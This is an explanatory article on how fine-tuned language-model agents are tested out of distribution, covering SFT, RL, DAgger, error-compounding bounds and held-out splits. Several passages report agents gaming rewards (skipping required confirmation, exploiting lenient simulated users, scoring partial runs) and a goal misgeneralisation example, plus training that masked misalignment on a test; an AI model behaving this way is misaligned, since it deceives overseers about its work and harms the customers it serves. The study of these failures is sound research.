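# Testing whether fine-tuned AI agents generalise beyond their training when they have many possible actions and long tasks

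## What is a fine-tuned agent, and what does it mean to test it out of distribution?

A fine-tuned agent is a large language model that developers have trained further to carry out tasks over many steps. It acts on software, reads the result and acts again. Such agents shop on websites, write code, operate office software and answer customers. An out-of-distribution test measures how an agent performs in conditions that differ from its training in a specified way, such as unfamiliar tools or a different kind of customer.

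Such tests are needed because developers train agents on a narrow set of environments and then deploy them across much broader ones, as Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* that most of the evidence on agents trained by reinforcement learning comes from the environment they were trained in, and often from closely overlapping tasks.

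### The agent loop

An imaginary online shop that sells household goods has fine-tuned a language model on its own customer service records. The resulting agent has twelve tools. Some read the shop's database (find a customer by e-mail, open an order), some change it (exchange an item, cancel an order), and one passes the conversation to a human. The example follows the design of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a real test that simulates a retailer with 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders, fifteen tools and a written set of shop rules, and uses a second language model to play the customer. The agent in that test sees only what the tools return and what the customer writes, not the database itself.

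Suppose a customer wants to exchange a desk lamp and an office chair. The first three steps might run as follows.

| Step | History the model reads | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h_1: shop rules, descriptions of the twelve tools, the customer's request | A message asking for the customer's e-mail address | The customer's reply with the address |
| 2 | h_2: all of h_1, the question, the reply | A call to the customer-lookup tool with that address | The customer's record, listing two orders |
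| 3 | h_3: all of h_2, the lookup call, the record | A call to the order tool with the first order number | The order: delivered, containing the lamp and the chair |

At the fourth step, the model reads everything in the table. All earlier text stays in the prompt, so if the agent had mistyped the address at step 2, the error message would appear in every later prompt of that conversation.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, write the history at step t as h_t = (q, a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}), where each a is an action, each o is the result that the environment returned, and q is the user's request. In the shop, q can stand for the whole opening prompt, including the rules and tool descriptions. The agent's policy, π, assigns a probability to every possible action given that history, and the action is a draw from those probabilities:

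a_t ~ π(a | h_t)

If the policy at h_3 gives probability 0.9 to opening the first order, 0.08 to opening the second and 0.02 to everything else, then at this point one run in ten does something other than open the first order, even though the customer's request is the same.

The action space is everything the agent can do at a step, so it is much larger than the list of tools. A call to the exchange tool, for example, contains an order number, the items to send back, the items wanted instead and a payment method. The agent can also write a message to the customer instead of calling a tool. Liu and colleagues therefore define an action as a string of text up to some maximum length. The size of this action space is one reason the number of possible histories grows so quickly.

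The environment is the other side of the loop: the database, the code behind the tools and the customer. The horizon is the number of steps a task takes. Test designers usually cap it; Yao and colleagues allow 30 actions per conversation, while Xi and colleagues set training limits between 5 turns for search questions and 30 for household chores in a text-based simulator. One complete run, from the first prompt to the last action, is a trajectory. For a trajectory of T steps, its probability is a product:

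p(trajectory) = p(q) × ∏ π(a_t | h_t) × p(o_t | h_t, a_t), with the product running over t = 1, …, T

Here p(q) is the chance that this opening prompt comes up, and p(o_t | h_t, a_t) is the chance that the environment returns this result. The model determines only π, and the other terms depend on the shop and its customers.

A grader then scores the trajectory. In the retail test of Yao and colleagues, the grader is a program that checks whether the final database matches the single correct outcome and whether the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. The agent earns a reward of 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

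### Two kinds of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from a base model, the model as it was before the training under study. The base model usually has abilities from earlier training. Xi and colleagues, for example, started from two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, an open model that already follows instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to imitate recorded trajectories. The shop takes conversations that its human staff handled and cuts each one into decisions, so a ten-step conversation yields ten training examples, each pairing a history h_i with the action a_i that the staff member took next. Training then adjusts the model to minimise the sum of −log π(a_i | h_i) over all examples, where a term is large when the model gives low probability to the staff member's action. Robotics researchers call the same method behavioural cloning (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep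 Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*). *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that most language agents learn this way, largely because many environments supply no reliable reward. Every history comes from a conversation that the staff handled, so the examples don't show what would have followed from an action that the staff member did not take.

In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model acts for itself, here in a copy of the shop with simulated customers, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as one that "finds its own data". In a common version, GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and each action receives the reward of its trajectory minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of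 eight attempts at the lamp-and-chair exchange succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every action in the two successful runs receives about +1.73 and every action in the six failures about −0.58. The model learns from its own histories, including its mistakes, but they all come from the training environment, with its twelve tools and simulated customers.

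*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of training methods around this difference in where trajectories come from, because it determines which histories the model learns from. Demonstrations can show a model something it would almost never have found on its own, while practice exposes the errors it actually makes. Developers often use both, and sometimes they have little choice, because if all eight attempts fail, the rewards do not differ and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Liu and colleagues had this problem in a simulated science laboratory, where their model's success rate stayed near zero even after extensive RL, so they had to begin with SFT on expert demonstrations.

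### In and out of distribution

The simplest test the shop could run is to set aside a random tenth of the conversations, train the agent on the rest, and then give it the tasks from the conversations set aside. This is a held-out test, which means only that the agent did not train on these particular items. They may otherwise resemble the training items in every respect. The test is also in distribution, because its items come from the same source in the same way as the training data.

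A test is out of distribution when its material comes from a different source than the training material, but researchers don't agree on what counts as different. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) studies generalisation to unseen tasks within one environment. Xi and colleagues use "held-out" for whole environments in which the agent did not train. Liu and colleagues count the move from shopping on Amazon to shopping on eBay as in-domain generalisation, and reserve "cross-domain" for substantially different tools, states or goals. If the household shop lent its agent to a competitor, these researchers would disagree about whether the agent was still within its training domain.

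Whether an input is out of distribution also depends on which stage of training is meant. A language model goes through several stages, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define an input as out of distribution for a given stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data. A complaint written in heavy slang may be familiar from pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns from a vast body of text, and yet have no counterpart in the shop's fine-tuning records. Wang and colleagues add that the pretraining data of many models is secret or only partly documented. Fine-tuning data is therefore the practical reference for a test, because the shop can search its own records and establish that something is missing from them, which it usually cannot do for pretraining data.

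Wang and colleagues suggest a probability threshold as one way to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. For agents, a threshold on the full history is of little use, because almost any exact sequence of thirty messages and tool calls is very improbable, even a routine one. It is more informative to say what changed and by how much. Lv and colleagues distinguish changes in the user's requests, in the tools, in the results that come back, and in the whole domain at once. Each kind of change can be small or large. For example, a tool's name can gain a meaningless suffix or be replaced by a random string, or the tool can keep its name but do something different. Another researcher can check and repeat a test described as "the same requests and rules, with random names for all twelve tools", but not one described only as "out of distribution".

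When researchers test a fine-tuned agent in an environment that its fine-tuning did not include, they usually measure transfer, which is the agent's score in that environment minus the base model's score there. Subtracting the base model's score is necessary because the base model may already have been good at the task.

### External and policy-induced shift

All the changes so far come from outside the agent: a new group of customers arrives, an error message takes a new form, or the shop renames a tool. In the product above, these external shifts change p(q), p(o_t | h_t, a_t) or the set of available actions.

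An agent can also reach unfamiliar histories without any outside change. Imagine that the shop's exchange tool works only once per order, so its experienced staff always asked for the complete list of items before using it. The fine-tuned agent usually does the same, but one day it exchanges the lamp straight away. The customer then brings up the chair, and the tool returns an error. The records contain no such situation, so the agent has no demonstration of how to apologise, explain the rule or hand the case over. This is policy-induced shift, in which the term that differs from the demonstrations is π itself. Yao and colleagues describe a GPT-4o agent that overlooked this kind of rule, exchanged one item first and left the second unexchanged.

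Santana describes how the problem compounds. A small deviation brings the agent to a history that its training covered poorly, where it is more likely to err, and the next history is even less familiar. The classical remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), is to let the learner act, ask the expert for the right action at each point the learner reached, add those answers to the training data and train again. This works, but an expert must be available throughout training. RL fine-tuning addresses the same weakness by training on the model's own histories, but it helps only with the kinds of histories that the training environment can produce.

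The two shifts mix in use. Lv and colleagues point out that a disturbance at one step enters the history and affects every later decision. A renamed tool, for example, is an external shift that lasts for the whole conversation, because the new name appears in the tool descriptions at every step. If the agent still calls the old name three times, the error messages that build up in the history result partly from its own actions. A test that gives the model recorded histories and compares its next action with the staff member's leaves out policy-induced shift entirely, because a human chose every earlier action. To observe that shift, a test has to let the agent run a task from start to finish.

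### Ability and disposition

Suppose a man writes to the shop, says he is a customer's husband and asks for her new address. The agent can look it up, but that doesn't mean it should. A test could measure either the agent's ability to find the address or how it tends to respond to such requests. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. Refusing harmful requests, respecting privacy and asking before spending a customer's money are propensities.

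Graders built to measure ability can miss an agent's dispositions. In the retail test of Yao and colleagues, the agent must get the customer's confirmation before a return, but the grader checks only the final database and the information the agent gave. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could skip the confirmation and still earn full reward. Slutzky and colleagues define ability and safety separately. They measure the ability to execute a task by expected total reward, and treat staying out of forbidden states and coping with disturbances as two further requirements for safety.

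The distinction between ability and disposition matters most out of distribution, where one can carry over without the other. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the standard example, a video-game agent that learned to collect a coin. In altered levels it could still run and jump to the end, but it no longer pursued the coin. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralisation, in which the agent becomes incompetent. It warns that measures to prevent incompetence can make a wrong goal more harmful, because the agent pursues it more effectively. The shop's agent might master a competitor's tools within minutes and use them to refund people who aren't eligible under the competitor's rules.

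An agent can also seem to behave well only because it lacks the ability to do otherwise. If it cannot operate a renamed lookup tool, it will not disclose anyone's address, and a test that counted only disclosures would appear to show better privacy. A disposition score from unfamiliar conditions therefore needs to be read alongside an ability score from the same conditions.

Tests of dispositions, like tests of abilities, need a stated point of reference. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites a finding that standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. For this model, moving from chat to agentic tasks was itself a distribution shift. Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas that resembled one of its tests for harmful conduct by agents. The model's misconduct on that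 test fell, but its results on separate automated audits did not improve. Anthropic considers such training risky because it weakens a test for misalignment without removing much of the misalignment.

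## Why do many possible actions and long tasks widen the range of prompts?

Because the history keeps every action and result, the number of prompts an agent could meet multiplies at each step.

### Counting histories

Suppose each of the shop agent's twelve tools has five plausible sets of arguments at any moment. The agent then has 60 possible actions per step, not counting free-text messages. After two steps there are 3,600 possible sequences of actions. After three there are 216,000, more than the shop could have on file if it had kept 100,000 conversations. After 30 steps there are 60^30, or about 2 × 10^53. If every action could also have two different results, such as success or an error message, there would be 120^30 possible histories, or about 2 × 10^62.

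The number of possible action sequences depends more on the horizon than on the number of actions, because the horizon is the exponent. For a 30-step task, doubling the actions from 60 to 120 multiplies the number of sequences by 2^30, or about a billion. Keeping 60 actions and doubling the horizon to 60 steps multiplies it by about 2 × 10^53.

The number of possible sequences greatly overstates the problem, even though no training set could cover a noticeable fraction of them, partly because a policy uses few of the actions open to it. For example, the policy at h_3 gave probability 0.9 to the first order, 0.08 to the second order and 0.02 to something else. The exponential of the entropy, a standard measure from information theory, converts this into an equivalent number of equally likely options, which is about 1.455 if "something else" counts as one action. Thirty such choices in a row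 give 1.455^30, or roughly 77,000 typical sequences.

Many histories are also equivalent for choosing the next action. The agent gets the same information from the lamp's order and the chair's order whichever it opens first, and returning a kettle is much like returning a toaster. Finally, the base model has seen many error messages, apologies and muddled complaints in pretraining, so it may still be able to handle a history that is missing from the fine-tuning data.

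### From counts to probabilities

For the shop, the useful quantity is how often the agent actually reaches an unfamiliar history. If it has a chance p of leaving the familiar ones at each step, and the steps are independent, then its chance of leaving them at some point in T steps is

1 − (1 − p)^T

With p = 1%, the risk is 5% after 5 steps, 26% after 30 and 63% after 100. To keep it at 5% over 100 steps, the shop would need to cut p to about 0.05%.

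The size of the action space affects the result through p, the probability that the agent takes an unfamiliar action at a given step. Suppose a policy has one familiar action at each step and gives every other action a probability of one in ten thousand. With 59 other actions, p is 0.59%, and the agent leaves the familiar histories in 16% of 30-step tasks. With 590 other actions, p is 5.9%, and it leaves them in 84% of tasks. A model that had learned to ignore the extra actions would not show this increase, so a large action space is a risk only to the extent that the policy gives the extra actions probability.

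Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, apply the same arithmetic to success. If a model gets each step right with probability p and a single error ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The length at which its success rate falls to s is then

H_s ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of finishing a 693-step task, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues present this as an illustration, because it assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that the model never corrects itself. Both assumptions can fail. An agent that reaches an unfamiliar history may recover at the next step, or it may keep making mistakes it would otherwise have avoided.

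### How errors compound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how bad the second case can get for a learner that imitates an expert's recorded actions, as in SFT. Let ε_t be the chance that the learner picks a different action from the expert's at step t, given a history that the expert produced. Let ε be the average of ε_t over all T steps, and suppose each step carries a penalty of at most 1, for instance because it is wrong or wasted.

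Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done. Its histories are therefore ones that the expert could have produced, and the error rates ε_t apply. After the mistake they no longer do, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong. A first mistake at step t has a probability of at most ε_t and affects at most T − t + 1 steps, so

extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ ε_t = εT²

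For ε = 0.01 and T = 30, the bound is 0.01 × 900 = 9 steps out of 30. If the expert had written every history, the same learner would make 0.3 mistakes per task on average.

How close the true cost comes to 9 depends on when the mistakes happen. An average error of 1% over 30 steps could mean a 30% chance of a mistake at step 1 and none afterwards. If that mistake ruins all 30 steps, the expected cost is 0.3 × 30 = 9, which is the bound. If the errors are spread evenly, the sum in the middle of the formula gives 0.01 × (30 + 29 + … + 1) = 4.65. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which each prediction is the input to the next. The paper's formula for that example gives about 3.9 mistakes with these numbers.

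This is why a high rate of agreement with recorded actions can be misleading. If the shop's agent looks up the wrong customer at step 2, everything it does afterwards concerns the wrong person. A wrong word in the farewell message does almost no harm, but each mistake counts as one disagreement in 30.

### Training on the learner's own histories

DAgger, in which the expert supplies the right action for histories that the learner itself has reached, changes the calculation. Ross and colleagues prove this by imagining a series of hybrids. In each one the learner takes the first t actions and the expert takes over for the rest. With t = 0 the expert does the whole task, and with t = T the learner does. Each hybrid differs from the one before it in a single action. If the learner chooses that action differently from the expert, the damage is at most u, defined as the most that one wrong action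 can cost when the expert handles everything after it. Adding up the T changes gives

extra cost ≤ uTε

where ε is now the learner's error rate on its own histories.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 30, the bound is 0.3 steps if u = 1 and 0.9 if u = 3. If u = 30, it is 9 again, so the improvement depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. A mistyped e-mail address is recoverable because the tool returns an error and a competent agent asks again, which takes a step or two. Exchanging the lamp without the chair is not recoverable if the exchange tool works only once per order. DAgger can teach the agent to explain the situation and hand over to a human, but no later action can complete the exchange, so the agent has to learn to avoid this kind of mistake.

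The two values of ε are also measured on different histories, and the learner's own are probably harder. Even so, an agent with a 3% error rate on its own histories and u = 3 would have a bound of 2.7 steps, well below the 9 steps for imitation at 1%. The method takes more of the expert's time, because the number of rounds of acting, labelling and retraining that the theory requires grows roughly in proportion to uT.

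### Does error have to grow with the horizon?

For many years researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to expect trouble from plain imitation on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this conclusion is too strong. They studied imitation with the logarithmic loss, the same −log π that SFT minimises, and found conditions under which its performance does not depend on the horizon at all:

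- The expert's policy is one that the model can represent exactly.
- The same parameters choose the action at every step, as in a language model.
- The total reward for a trajectory has a fixed ceiling R, however long the trajectory is. A grader that awards 1 for success and 0 for failure meets this condition.

For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a finite set Π of candidate policies, the learner's expected reward then falls short of the expert's by at most

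8R × ln(2|Π| / δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. T does not appear. With R = 1, a toy set of one million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 1.4 percentage points, whether the task takes 30 steps or 300.

The proof is based on whole runs. A run in which the learner deviates from the expert loses at most R, however many deviations follow. Because the two behave identically up to the first deviation, the chance that they differ somewhere in a run is the same whether the learner or the expert is in control. This avoids converting an error rate on the expert's histories into one on the learner's, the step that produced the extra factor of T. The earlier figures of 26% and 63% came from fixing the error at 1% per step and lengthening the task. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations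 and bound the chance of a deviation anywhere in the run.

Experts who vary their behaviour are harder to imitate. If the shop's staff answer the same message differently on different days, the shortfall shrinks more slowly with the number of demonstrations n, in proportion to 1/√n. If penalties also add up at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T². Foster and colleagues proved that querying the expert during training, as DAgger does, gives no general improvement in these settings, but they expect it to help with particular problems in practice.

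Their experiments fit the theory, including its limits. A network's shortfall did not grow with the horizon when it imitated an expert at controlling a simulated walking figure or playing an Atari game, but the shortfall did grow when the task was to close a series of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute that growth to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences.

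For language agents, the condition most likely to fail is that the model can represent the expert. Developers often train a small model on the output of a much larger one, and human experts may know things that are not in the prompt, such as what a customer said on the phone last week. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proved that when this condition fails, the error can again depend on the horizon. Next-token training can produce a model whose error is larger than that of the best available model by a factor proportional to the length of the sequence.

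*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this happens with unlimited data and without drift into unfamiliar histories. A model has to use one parameter for two kinds of context, and the rare kind has probability 1/H, where H is the length of the sequence in tokens. The logarithmic loss adds up over all H tokens, so the badly fitting rare sequences affect the parameter as much as the common ones. Training therefore chooses a value that fits the rare context but not the common one. Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that reduces the amplification from order H to order √H. They also showed that, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can do better in general if it must return a model of the same kind. For 10,000 tokens, the algorithm reduces the factor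 from order 10,000 to order 100. These theorems cover simple linear models that choose between two tokens, so the numbers don't apply to a language model, but the mechanism might.

Much worse results are possible when actions are continuous quantities, such as the forces in a robot's joints. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which the ratio of the imitator's error during execution to its error on the expert's data grows exponentially with the number of steps in the task. This happens even though the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps small disturbances. The result applies to imitators that are also smooth and simple. Committing to several actions at a time or training on sufficiently varied demonstrations can avoid it. An agent that writes text or calls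 tools chooses among discrete tokens, and Simchowitz and colleagues note that the growth is at most polynomial for discrete actions.

In theory, therefore, the dependence on the horizon for agents like the shop's can range from none to quadratic, according to how well the model can match the expert, how the reward adds up and whether the agent can recover from mistakes. We have to measure a real agent to find out which case applies.

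### Measured drift in language agents

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the histories of imitating agents diverge from their expert's. The agents repaired software bugs, a task that can take up to 80 turns of searching files, editing code and running tests. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The imitating agents were two open models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, that had already been trained with SFT on the expert's trajectories.

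Lauffer and colleagues picked ten random problems and ran each model 50 times. At every turn, they used an embedding model, which places similar texts close together, to convert the full history into a list of 4,096 numbers. They then fitted a bell-shaped distribution to groups of ten histories from each side and calculated the Fréchet distance between the two, which increases when their centres move apart or their spreads differ. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then rose steadily. It stayed very low throughout between random subsets of the expert's own runs, so the rise is not due only to long histories being more diverse.

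This is direct evidence of policy-induced shift, because the student and expert worked on the same problems with the same kinds of tools. But the measurement is rough. Ten points are very few for describing a distribution in 4,096 dimensions, and late turns include only the runs that have not yet finished, which may be the ones that went badly. Distance in an embedding also does not show that the student performs worse at the later turns.

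Lauffer and colleagues tested that connection by changing the training data. The student starts a task, and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30. They keep only the runs whose final code passes the tests, and train the student only on the expert's part. This trains the student to continue from situations it created itself. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the expert took over, found it and fixed it.

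Lauffer and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. It solved 31.2% before this training. After training on 961 of the mixed trajectories and 961 ordinary expert ones, it solved 39.0%, which is 23 more issues than after training on 2,000 expert trajectories alone. Adding more expert trajectories raised the score to 40.0%. When they also trained on the student's part of each run, the score fell to 31.8%, erasing almost the entire gain. Seeing its own histories helped the student only when it learned to take good actions in them.

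The gain is real but modest compared with the variation between test set-ups. For example, an earlier model, SWE-smith-LM-32B, had a published score of 40.2% on the same benchmark, but Lauffer and colleagues measured 36.4% when they ran it themselves. Their comparison of their own training sets is more reliable because they evaluated all of those models in the same way.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) followed the original algorithm more closely in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. At each turn, either the student or a stronger teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher is chosen less often as training proceeds. Whoever acts, the student learns from the action the teacher would have taken. In a simpler variant, the student acts up to some turn and the teacher completes the task. Li and colleagues compared both versions with existing methods on 466 of the SWE-bench Verified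 issues, using students with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Training method | Who produces the histories | What the student learns from | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| RL (GRPO) | Student | Whether the tests pass | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT | Teacher | The teacher's actions | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | The teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens | 23.4% | 26.2% |
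| Student, then teacher | Both, with one switch | The teacher's actions | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, mixed by turn | Both, turn by turn | The teacher's actions | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The smaller student solved about 20 more issues when trained with DAgger than with SFT, and the larger one solved about 30 more. The low figures for RL are only weak evidence against it, because that run used 293 training tasks, compared with 2,338 for the other methods, and a weak student usually succeeds too rarely to learn from reward alone.

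Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student drifted from the teacher during training. They let the student work on 100 tasks and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its token probabilities and the teacher's on the histories the student reached. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Under SFT, which trains the student to imitate the teacher on the teacher's histories, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, but further training raised it to 0.126. Under DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

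A smaller experiment in a computer game shows the same gap between the two kinds of histories. In *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), a fast model trained to copy a slower teacher chose the teacher's action 98.4% of the time in situations from the teacher's play, but less often in situations from its own. Retraining the model on situations from its own play reduced the disagreement, but the retrained model had also seen more data in total, which could explain part of the improvement.

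All these corrections rely on the teacher choosing good actions in the student's situation, which becomes doubtful once the student has drifted far enough. *SOD* (2026), a study of small agents that learn from larger ones, found that the divergence between student and teacher accelerates as failed tool calls accumulate. The paper's explanation is that the teacher, too, has rarely encountered prompts with several such errors. *Stochastic Teacher Intervention for Agentic On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes several methods that address this problem. One monitors the student's trajectory and, when the student strays too far, returns to the last safe point and has the teacher continue from there.

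Unfamiliarity may not be the only reason one error leads to others. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and almost all the models got the first step right. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of them when answering without intermediate reasoning, made an error within 15 turns in more than half its runs.

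To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the prompt with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the prompt. Raising the share of errors lowered accuracy at that turn further, and larger models were no less affected. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue text the way it began, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. If so, the model errs because it follows the pattern of its history too closely, rather than because it fails to recognise the history. Models that reason before answering did not show the effect. The constant error rate in the simple calculations above is therefore too optimistic for some models and roughly right for others.

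### What reinforcement learning removes and what it leaves

RL fine-tuning needs no expert to label the student's histories. The model practises on its own runs, so its policy π produces the histories both in training and in use, which largely removes the policy-induced mismatch. If the agent tends to exchange the lamp too early, it will also do so in training, see the error message and receive no reward.

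The other factors in a trajectory's probability, the opening prompts and the environment's results, stay as the training environment has set them. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, put this into a pair of bounds for agents that hold conversations. When an agent trains on fixed records, the difference in total reward between its policy and the one that produced the records is at most

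R_max × Σ (T − i) ε_i, with the sum running over i = 0, …, T − 1

where R_max is the largest possible reward per step and ε_i measures how far the two policies differ at step i. Training on the agent's own conversations with a simulated user removes this source of error. But the difference between the agent's reward with simulated users and its reward with real ones has a bound of exactly the same form, in which δ_i, the difference between the simulated and the real user's replies, takes the place of ε_i. If δ_i is 0.01 at each of 30 steps, the bound is 4.65 × R_max, the same triangular sum as for evenly spread imitation errors. A small inaccuracy in the simulated customer can therefore compound over a conversation just as a small inaccuracy in the agent can.

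These are upper limits, and a real agent may do far better. Still, Wang, Yuan and colleagues found that language models that were only instructed to play a user tended to accept incorrect answers or give away the solution early. An agent trained with these simulated users can earn reward by exploiting their leniency. When the researchers first trained the simulator to imitate real people's side of recorded conversations, the agents that learned from it performed better.

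The shop could improve its simulated customers in the same way, but RL would still show the agent only what the simulated shop can produce. If every simulated customer has an e-mail address on file, the agent will never practise with one who has none. If the exchange tool keeps its name throughout training, the agent never learns what to do when the name changes. RL also gives the agent little practice with mistakes it has learned to avoid. Once it exchanges the lamp too early in only one conversation in ten thousand, it will rarely encounter the consequences in training, although a new kind of customer might make that mistake common again.

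More data from the same environment does not solve this. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, point out that if the situations an expert meets in a new environment never occur in the training environment, even unlimited training demonstrations do not determine the right actions. They propose letting the agent stop. Their algorithm selects a small group of alternative policies that all agree with the training demonstrations, and the agent continues only while they all choose the same action as it does. Under the assumptions of their proof, the agent rarely stops in the training environment, and in the new one it performs nearly as well as the expert until it stops. In the shop, stopping could mean passing the conversation to a human. The method needs records of the situations an expert encountered in the new environment, but not of what the expert did.

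## What does success on held-out tasks and users show?

Success on a random held-out test shows that an agent can handle new tasks from the same source as its training tasks. The agent may still fail on tasks from other sources, because training and test tasks usually share far more than the skill the test is supposed to measure.

### What a random split leaves unchanged

The shop set aside a random tenth of the conversations. The requests in them are new to the agent, but the twelve tools have the same names and arguments as in training and return errors in the same words. If the shop wrote its tasks from templates, the test tasks follow the same templates. The same program grades the training and test tasks, and the same customers, real or simulated, appear in both.

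An agent can rely on any of these regularities instead of a skill. If the replacement item is in stock in every exchange task, an agent that never checks the stock scores as well as one that does. If the simulated customer gives the order number whenever the agent asks twice, the agent can learn to ask twice instead of looking it up. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* that an RL policy can earn reward by exploiting the formats of the tool calls, the way the grader reads results, or the task templates, and that a holdout from the same environment shares all of them. They therefore used their 40-task holdout only to check that the training pipeline worked. The agent gained more on it than on any of five outside benchmarks.

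An early version of Mehta and colleagues' reward scored partial runs, and the agent learned to produce partial runs that scored well instead of completing the task. The researchers noticed this and abandoned that version. Held-out tasks scored the same way would have rewarded the same behaviour.

However, if the shop's future conversations come from the same source as its past ones, the average score on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the agent's average score in use, and no other test estimates it more directly. An agent that never checks the stock does no harm in a shop where everything is always in stock. Experienced employees also depend on their firm's own software and procedures, and a test on tools the agent will never use would measure something the shop doesn't need. The random test still detects an agent that has memorised individual conversations, and it includes policy-induced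 shift if the agent runs the tasks itself.

But the reply holds only if deployment matches training in its tools, tasks and users, and the random split provides no evidence that it does. To check this, the shop would have to compare its records with what happens after launch.

The reply also does not cover the grader, because the grading program is not part of deployment. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench, the customer service test by Yao and colleagues, and then asked them whether the agent had completed the task. The participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it scored 1. The participants may have been wrong in some of these cases, since a customer can be satisfied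 with a refund that the rules forbid. Still, an agent that trains on such a grader can learn to score well without satisfying customers, and a held-out test with the same grader will count that as success.

### Holding out whole kinds of task

In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) used ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household chores, to test how much a standard train-test split can miss about generalisation. ALFWorld's tasks fall into six groups, such as cleaning an object and putting it away, and its official "unseen" test contains new tasks from the same groups.

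They used plain SFT with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on the official test from 29.9% to 94.1%, compared with 89.6% for a rule-based expert program. Other researchers' more elaborate methods scored between 66% and 85% with the same model, although differences in set-up make that comparison rough. A researcher who saw only the 94.1% score might conclude that the agent had mastered household chores.

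Ferraz and colleagues then trained on three of the six groups: placing an object, cleaning and placing an object, and examining an object under a lamp. They held out the other three, which involved heating an object, cooling an object and placing two objects. They did the same with ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory for school science, where the held-out tasks included mixing chemicals, testing conductivity and growing plants. The table gives success rates before and after training for three of their models.

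| Environment | Model | Familiar groups | Held-out groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.6% → 86.3% | 23.0% → 21.3% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 6.9% → 98.6% | 3.3% → 23.0% |
| ALFWorld | Ministral 3-8B | 8.2% → 98.6% | 0.0% → 34.4% |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.2% → 24.7% | 3.1% → 7.8% |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 3.5% → 43.5% | 3.1% → 14.1% |
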